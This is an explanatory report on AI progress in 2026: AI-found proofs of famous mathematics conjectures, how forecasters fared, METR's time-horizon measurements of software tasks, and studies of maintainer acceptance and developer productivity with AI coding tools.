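On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. The equations describe how fluids flow. The question was whether a smooth flow can develop a point where the speed becomes infinite, and the proof shows that it can. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and exchanged almost 5 million messages, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.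 In another 17 hours, a second model translated the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The computing cost several million dollars.

On 18 October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension, and a Lean proof was ready the next day. Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time, so that at a typical moment it is far less concentrated than at its peak. Three mathematicians had proved this in two dimensions in 2019. The model's proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to turn in all directions, which people had proved in three dimensions only in 2025. These details come from the company's statement, as translated in IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026).

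On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and within a day two groups of Lean specialists had confirmed that it is correct. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the work took about six weeks. In a note quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. Anthropic reports that when someone had earlier asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis, it only improved a related result.

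Failures like that one rarely become public, so it is hard to tell how reliable these systems are. After the ten results in August, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) therefore chose 68 important open problems in advance and gave five AI models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. In the same month, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of Tier 4.

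That contrast overstates the gap between hard exercises and research. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, which can take more effort than finding the argument, and Bloom had picked the hardest and most interesting problems. Spending on the whole test was capped at $20,400 per model, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes alone. The 3% is still the better guide to what an ordinary researcher with a small budget could have expected on an open problem that September.

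### The Millennium Prize forecast

In August and September 2025, a year before the Navier–Stokes proof, LEAP asked its panel for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help solve one. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving 30% or less and another quarter giving 81% or more.

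Forecasters who gave low figures often pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 25 years. This base rate is weak evidence because the estimate depends heavily on when counting starts. Counting from the creation of the prize, one solution in 25 years implies a 45% chance of at least one more in the next 15 (1 − e^(−15/25)). But most of the problems are much older than the prize. If each had been open for about a century, one solution in a combined 700 years implies only a 12% chance that any of the remaining six would be solved within 15 years (1 − e^(−6 × 15/700)). Both estimates describe people working without capable AI, so neither was much help in forecasting 2026.

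High forecasters relied more on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Low forecasters tended to ignore this or dismiss it as corporate talk. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Hassabis's timing was right to within about two months, although a rival company reached the milestone first.

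Whether the panel was wrong depends on the resolution criteria. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve "no". Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, had read these rules and gave 2% for 2027, as he explains in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. His forecast gets a far better score than the median expert's under the official rules and a worse one if the proof itself counts:

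| Forecast for 2027 | Brier score under Clay's rules | Brier score if the proof counts |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Mayland, 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 |

Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the median expert's figure, and 80% for 2040. The 2030 question is still open. Recognition could come as early as late 2028, but it took seven years for the one problem solved before 2026. The institute also hasn't decided whether AI-assisted work qualifies for the prize, because its rules date from "a pre-AI era", as its president told the BBC (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

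A straight line between the median expert's figures reaches 50% in mid-2037. Subtracting two years for Clay's waiting period implies an even chance of a proof by about 2035, roughly nine years too late.

Forecasts hardly improved as the results came in. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that a further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. A week before the Riemann proof, the Metaculus forecast for it was 2035, and a month before, Tao had suggested "maybe 2050". When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, Claude estimated 0.05%. After the proof, traders raised the chance of P versus NP, another Millennium problem, being settled before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Zvi thinks they overreacted, though he also thinks the earlier price was too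 low.

In July 2026 a social media user called Myk named almost the exact day, writing that the Riemann hypothesis would fall on 21 November. The post was a joke, since it also had Gödel's theorem falling in February 2027 and a proof that "scale is a spatial dimension" the day after. Matt Schwartz has a better claim to foresight, because he bet $200 in December 2024 that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved by the end of 2026. But he got even odds, and one win at even odds is weak evidence of skill.

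### Why success carried over to research

A famous conjecture has most of the features of a bounded task, even though mathematical research seems open-ended. Somebody wrote down the goal decades ago, and the relevant knowledge is in published papers. A failed attempt wastes computing time but harms nobody, so a company can run thousands of them.

Lean also checks proofs automatically. Thirty experts needed two days to grade 39 answers for First Proof, while software checked all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof in about a day. Lean immediately shows which step of a model's attempt fails, so the model can try again without waiting for a human reader. This removes the obstacle that Tao described in 2025. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove, but that takes little time compared with reading the proof.

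The systems also have unusual persistence and breadth of knowledge. Bloom says that to find the new arrangement of points, a human would have had to spend a long time on the problem, work on the assumption that Erdős was wrong, think of translating his construction into more general number systems, and know a specialised branch of number theory. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* recounts that few people met all four conditions. In First Proof, one system succeeded with a method that the problem's authors had noticed but found too tedious to try.

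Human work had often brought the problem close to a solution. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the strategy behind the Navier–Stokes proof and lacked only the last major step. One of OpenAI's ten results in August starts from where Henry Yuen's 2016 paper stopped. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he had given the problem to GPT-5.5 a month earlier and that it had made little progress. The autumn's results may therefore have come quickly partly because people had left many projects half-finished, and AI could run out of these.

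### What a proof leaves undone

Mathematicians want to know why a statement is true, and they may not learn that from a checked proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the Riemann proof, said that "we just don't know what the proof is", according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of it either. Many researchers had valued the problem because they expected a solution to require a new theory. Mathematicians may need months or years to find out whether the proof contains one or combines existing techniques on a huge scale.

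An AI's explanation of a proof can be unreliable even when the proof is sound. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the paper published with it, according to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times. Hansen believes the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Lean checks only the code, so it doesn't guarantee that the proof in the paper is correct.

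People also chose all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. There is no automatic way to mark decisions about which questions deserve years of effort, or the concepts invented to ask them, and both may take decades to prove worthwhile. Mathematicians also teach, supervise students and referee papers, and the many long proofs written by AI have given them more to referee. Even a correctly dated forecast that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis would have given little information about those parts of the job.

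Mathematicians' working habits are nevertheless changing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Some of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose AI use. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

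## Software engineering: forecasting how long a task AI can finish

Coding tests are easy to score because a computer can check a program by running it. But a test marked out of 100% soon stops being useful for forecasting, because nobody can extend a trend past the top mark. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, proposed a scale without a fixed top in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A task's length is the time a human expert takes to complete it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

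### How METR measures a time horizon

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Training a classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists deliberate attempts to fool it takes about four hours, according to The Decoder. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to finish the tasks as fast as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses an estimate.

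Each model then attempts every task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, the same S-shaped function that Frey and Osborne used for occupations:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the probability that the model finishes a task, t is the time a human expert takes, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1. Since the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, that length is:

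h₈₀ = h × 2^(−1.386 ÷ β)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures give a β of about 0.41, so halving the length of a task raises the model's odds of success by about half. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. On the same curve, the 98% horizon would be about 20 seconds, though METR has far too few tasks for the curve to be reliable at that level.

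The horizon measures how long tasks take people, though people often misread it as how long a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have an even chance on every task near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

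The horizon also depends on whose completion times are used and on the kind of work. METR's professionals started each task without prior context, as a new freelancer would, and someone who already knew the code would have needed less time. One of the measure's main developers at METR (2026) writes in a note on its limits that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the model must operate a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

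### A twelve-month forecast

To extend the trend, a forecaster needs a starting horizon and a doubling time:

Later horizon = starting horizon × 2^(months ÷ doubling time)

Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes is 289 minutes. Twelve months later, in late 2026, the two most quoted rates give very different answers:

Doubling every seven months: 289 × 2^(12/7) = 948 minutes, or about 16 hours

Doubling every four months: 289 × 2^(12/4) = 2,312 minutes, or about 39 hours

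Both rates come from METR's data, and they differ mainly because their trend lines start in different years. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. A doubling time of 89 days, or about three months, would give 77 hours. Epoch AI also found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily mark the answers. This supports using the recent rate for software, but not for work in general.

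The starting figure is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Even if the seven-month doubling time were exactly right, those limits would become 6 and 67 hours after a year.

The doubling time is more certain than any single horizon because it is estimated from many models over several years. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size would move a milestone's forecast date by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which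 could distort the doubling time.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She started with the long-run trend, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her answer because progress might have sped up.

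Within weeks, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low. As she explains in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, the new model solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Cotra no longer believed that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

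Others expected a slowdown. A blog post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, put the recent doubling time at 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Its author thought companies had gained a temporary boost by spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score. The author's best guess was that growth would return to its older pace in 2026 or 2027. The evidence so far suggests otherwise, at least for one company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic's own index of its models' capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

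The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about the 80% horizon between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The expert median will be right only if the best horizon grows by no more than another 10% in the almost eight months that remain.

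The panel seems to have extended the older trend. Starting from 1.5 hours and doubling every seven months gives 3.4 or 3.5 hours by the end of December, almost exactly the median forecasts of the experts and superforecasters. Doubling every four months gives 6.4 hours.

The experts look even more cautious on a second question, where they gave an even chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Growing from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours takes 1.2 doublings, which would be complete by September 2027 at the seven-month rate. Reaching eight hours only in 2030 would imply a doubling time of about three years. No trend in METR's data is close to that slow, though medians from two separate questions needn't fit together perfectly. On the same question, the superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

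*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the opposite direction. It described AI taking over coding and then AI research, and reaching superintelligence, during 2027. On a typical path that fits this schedule, the 80% horizon would be about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026, or 35 times the expert panel's figure for the same date. To get there from 3 hours 6 minutes in May, the horizon would have had to double every six or seven weeks.

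### Grading AI 2027

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project reviewed its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It scored each prediction by speed, where 100% means progress kept up with the scenario and 50% means it went half as fast. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's first twenty months of events would take about thirty-one months.

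| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall figure of 65% comes from grouping the predictions by category before averaging. Counting all fifteen separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the group considers less informative about AI's abilities. In a second grading later in 2026, the range was 70 to 90%. By then the group had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor SWE-bench forecast, so the two results alone don't show that AI caught up with the scenario.

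The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical path from the group's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the group's published graph, which contained an error. The first comparison is a fairer test of the model, while the second is a fairer test of the forecast because readers in 2025 could see only the published curve.

The scenario was not its authors' central forecast either. In the 2026 grading, Daniel Kokotajlo gave 2029 as his median for full automation of coding, and Eli Lifland gave the early 2030s. Their dates had moved later during 2025. Zvi recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the group moved its forecasts earlier again after METR's report on Anthropic. He thinks people who changed their minds because of that report should have done so months before, since the companies had already described how fast they were progressing.

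### The 2025 AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a larger test of one-year forecasts. Around the start of 2025, it asked people to predict five benchmark scores for the end of the year and several effects of AI on the world. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, some respondents saw higher starting scores than others.

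| Benchmark | Best score at the start (after o3) | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

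The median forecast was closer to the actual result than a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified if o3's score is the starting point. It was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was furthest off on Cybench, where many respondents cited how hard the test looked instead of extrapolating from past scores. Some also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

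The respondents' forecasts were less accurate outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed revenue would double or triple each year, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct starting figure, whereas revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

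They made the opposite error about public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did. The figure had been about 0.4% in 2024, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

In three more questions, respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no result because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

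AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The survey therefore shows that the median forecast of a large group of young enthusiasts can predict benchmark scores a year ahead fairly well, but it can't show that AI researchers in general would do as well, or that the same group could forecast ten years ahead.

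The forecasters' success at predicting benchmarks doesn't support their dates for human-level AI, because people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, AI Futures Project suggests that, taken naively, good benchmark forecasts put the world roughly on track for human-level AI in 2030, the respondents' median. But respondents who expected it after 2030 predicted the benchmarks just as well.

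### Running out of long tasks

METR can measure a model's horizon only if its tasks include some that the model fails. After the January revision, it had 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. Only five of those 31 lengths came from timing people, and the rest were estimates. Just five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and none exceeded 30 hours.

The intervals widened as models improved. For Opus 4.6, the estimate was 12 hours, but the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so the results no longer put a firm upper limit on its ability. David Rein of METR stressed on Twitter that the Opus 4.6 estimate was very noisy. Nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or due to chance. In May, METR added a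 warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

That warning means Cotra's January forecast largely can't be scored. Her median of 24 hours was well above the 16-hour limit, and the low end of her range was only just below it. The tasks could show that a model had passed 16 hours, but not whether it had reached 24 or 100. Forecasters could have foreseen this problem, because METR had already published its task lengths when Cotra made the forecast.

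The 80% horizon stays within the measurable range for longer, but it depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model's results on very easy tasks affect its estimated success on hard ones. METR (2026) reports that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Mythos's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes could therefore have been more than six hours with a different curve. That difference is larger than the increase the panel expected in 2026.

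A cruder method is to infer the horizon from a model's general capability score. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 critique by Ramez Naam, describes this estimate. If Todd's estimate refers to 50% success, it falls within the range Cotra gave in January and well below her revised guess. Naam's own comparison implies 80% horizons of roughly six to nine hours for the models in use at Google and OpenAI. If so, the panel's 3.4 hours was far too low, the four-month trend was about right, and the three weeks on *AI 2027*'s schedule was far too high. But these figures depend on the old relationship between the index and the horizon still holding for much stronger models.

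METR has since added harder tasks, including some that would take people far longer than the old ones and others that call for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where judgement matters. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

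### A new set of tasks is a new scale

New tasks can extend the range, but they also change what is being forecast. METR's January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, though the models had not changed. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The revision alone could have decided a bet made on the old measure.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited public data on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. For the seven systems with horizons on both versions, a doubling on the old version tended to match an increase by a factor of about 2.3 (2^1.206) on the new one. Multiplying every old figure by a constant therefore wouldn't convert it to the new scale. The conversion is uncertain because it rests on only seven systems, and the factor's 95% interval is 2.0 to 2.6.

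Costa's audit found another weakness in forecasts that explain progress by the computing power used in training. Only seven of the 62 systems had public figures for both training compute and the time horizon, too few to separate the effect of computing power from that of better methods or data. Companies had not published the compute for most closed models, and METR's measurements in his sample included no open-weight models, which anyone can download.

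He also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record, or 73%, came from METR. Those results share the same tasks and scoring methods, so they don't confirm one another as independent measurements would. His sample was incomplete, but it shows how much the public evidence depends on one organisation.

Costa asks forecasters who publish a date to also name the exact benchmark version, explain how they would convert results if it changes, and specify the model, its tools and its computing budget. They should also say which data support the trend, how far those data depend on one source, and how they will score the forecast later. Cotra's forecast would have been easier to judge with a rule for what to do if METR ran out of tasks.

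### When a long project is many short ones

Longer tasks may not solve the problem, because Cotra doubts that the scale means much beyond a few weeks. One person debugging a failed test for an hour can't usefully hand each step to someone else, since every step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide. In an online shop, for example, one programmer can build the checkout page while another builds the stock list. Projects that take years of labour nearly always have smaller parts, so a year-long program may be a collection of tasks that each last a few weeks.

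If that is right, a model that reliably finishes 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any length. Some AI agents would divide the work and keep records, and others would complete the parts. The measured horizon could then rise sharply without a matching jump in ability, and a forecast that assumes a steady doubling time would badly underestimate the horizon.

Cotra doesn't expect this to work completely, because people on a large project benefit from understanding all of it. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might take two months. She reports a colleague's suggestion to measure difficulty by how long a large team, rather than one person, would need. The two times are nearly the same for a one-hour bug but could differ enormously for a year-long project.

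Under METR's definition of a task, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them at once. If most long projects can be divided in the same way, METR will struggle to find genuine tasks that take several months. A forum discussion, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, raises the possibility of replacing the original measure with others, many of which would not be in human hours. There would then be no results to check forecasts stated in hours against.

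### Horizons inside AI companies

Critics also question how much METR's tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a computer can score all the tasks and that none involves other people or competing AI agents, a limit METR acknowledges. He also argues that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers.

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with each group placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. The horizon doubled about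 every five months, close to METR's recent rate, but it was much shorter than METR's.

Reliability improved less. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest. The horizons he infers from the benchmark are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

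Part of that gap may come from which people were timed. An expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast as the outsiders METR timed, so a job that METR would call ten hours might count as one hour inside a company. Even a full tenfold difference would leave a gap of three to four times. Success at OpenAI also varied by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

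## Software engineering: from passing tests to useful work

Time-horizon measurements and most coding benchmarks count a task as done when the program passes a set of tests. Whoever pays for the work also wants code that the people responsible for the software will accept, that takes less of their time than writing it themselves would, and that somebody will use.

A small task from stdlib, a large open-source JavaScript library, shows what tests can miss. The developers wanted a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. A family emoji is several characters joined together, so an ordinary cut can break it apart. A human developer wrote the function and 26 tests, one of which checks that the first three characters of "hello" come out as "hel". When METR gave an AI agent the same task, the agent added checks that the inputs were a text and two whole numbers, which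 the human version lacks. The tests supply only valid inputs, so they can't show whether these checks are a sensible precaution or clutter. They also don't show whether the agent documented the function or wrote tests of its own.

### From passing tests to acceptance

That function was one of 18 tasks in a small comparison from August 2025. The agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be added to the project without changes. The four attempts that had passed the developers' tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or poor documentation. The staff estimated that fixing those four would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the tasks had taken people. These were rough guesses by people outside the projects,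 and they cover only four attempts.

A larger study in March 2026 used real maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. METR recruited four from three well-known Python projects to review 296 AI-written fixes for problems from SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already adopted, and they didn't know which fixes came from people. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes. Most of the rejected ones were probably only slightly short of the standard, since the maintainers rated the average human fix as 90% of the way to acceptable.

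METR therefore treats 68% as full marks:

Adjusted acceptance = share of AI fixes accepted ÷ 0.68

On average, the five models in the study passed the tests on about 56% of the problems, but the maintainers would have accepted their fixes for just over a fifth. The study's adjustment, which converts a 34% acceptance rate to a score of 50%, raises the average acceptance rate to just under a third. That leaves a gap of 24 percentage points between passing the tests and being good enough to use. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

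The adjustment is reasonable but imprecise because it relies on only 47 human fixes. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between roughly 17 and 30 points. METR's published margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. Even with a gap of about 17 points, a benchmark score would considerably overstate how much of the code a project could use.

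The maintainers rejected some fixes that had passed the tests because they didn't solve the problem, and others because they broke something else. The mildest complaint was poor code quality, such as long-winded code or a disregard for the project's conventions. Newer models tended to fail for milder reasons. The maintainers accepted hardly more fixes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, they complained only about the quality of the newer model's code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, where OpenAI's GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

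METR doesn't call the gap a fixed limit of ability, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually gets comments from the maintainer and tries again. Better instructions might also prevent many complaints about style. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the AI. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. When it kept only the models that had led the field on release, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

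### Forecasting the time saved

If someone spends 26 minutes repairing an AI contribution that would have taken 78 minutes to write by hand, AI saves time only if explaining the task, waiting and reading the result take less than 52 minutes in total. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured the total time, including these steps, in a randomised trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

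Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from projects on which they had worked for five years on average. For each of the 246 tasks they completed, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Before the draw, the developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. Becker and colleagues also described the study to economists and machine-learning experts and paid them more for closer predictions. The table converts the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

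| Forecaster | Minutes with AI | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | 61 | 58 too few |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 62 | 57 too few |
| The developers, beforehand | 76 | 43 too few |
| The developers, looking back | 80 | 39 too few |
| "No change" | 100 | 19 too few |
| **Measured** | **119** | |

All three groups expected AI to save time, but the work took longer with it. The result is uncertain, with a plausible range of 102 to 139 minutes, but every group's average forecast is far outside that range. A forecast of "no change", which requires no knowledge of programming, would have been more accurate than all three.

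The experts had some basis for their optimism. Two earlier experiments on artificial programming tasks found that AI made people 21% and 56% faster. One of those tasks was to write a very basic web server, a self-contained job that resembles much of the models' training data. The projects in the trial averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew unwritten facts about them that weren't available to the AI. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Screen recordings show that they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting for the AI and checking its output.

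The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times, and their estimates of its effect hardly changed after they had used it throughout the study. A survey in which programmers report that AI saves them a fifth of their time is therefore weak evidence that it does. The study is also a poor guide to how AI affects someone starting a new program, because it covered only sixteen people working on code they knew very well, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from them.

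### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten developers from the first trial and 47 new developers. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the returning developers' time by 18% and the newcomers' by 4%. The plausible ranges ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

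METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, so the trial was missing some of the people who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

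Holding back a single task like that can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine ordinary tasks that take 2 hours each by hand, and AI saves 10% on each of them. A tenth task takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI:

All ten tasks: 38 hours by hand, 18.2 hours with AI, a saving of 52%

The nine tasks submitted: 18 hours by hand, 16.2 hours with AI, a saving of 10%

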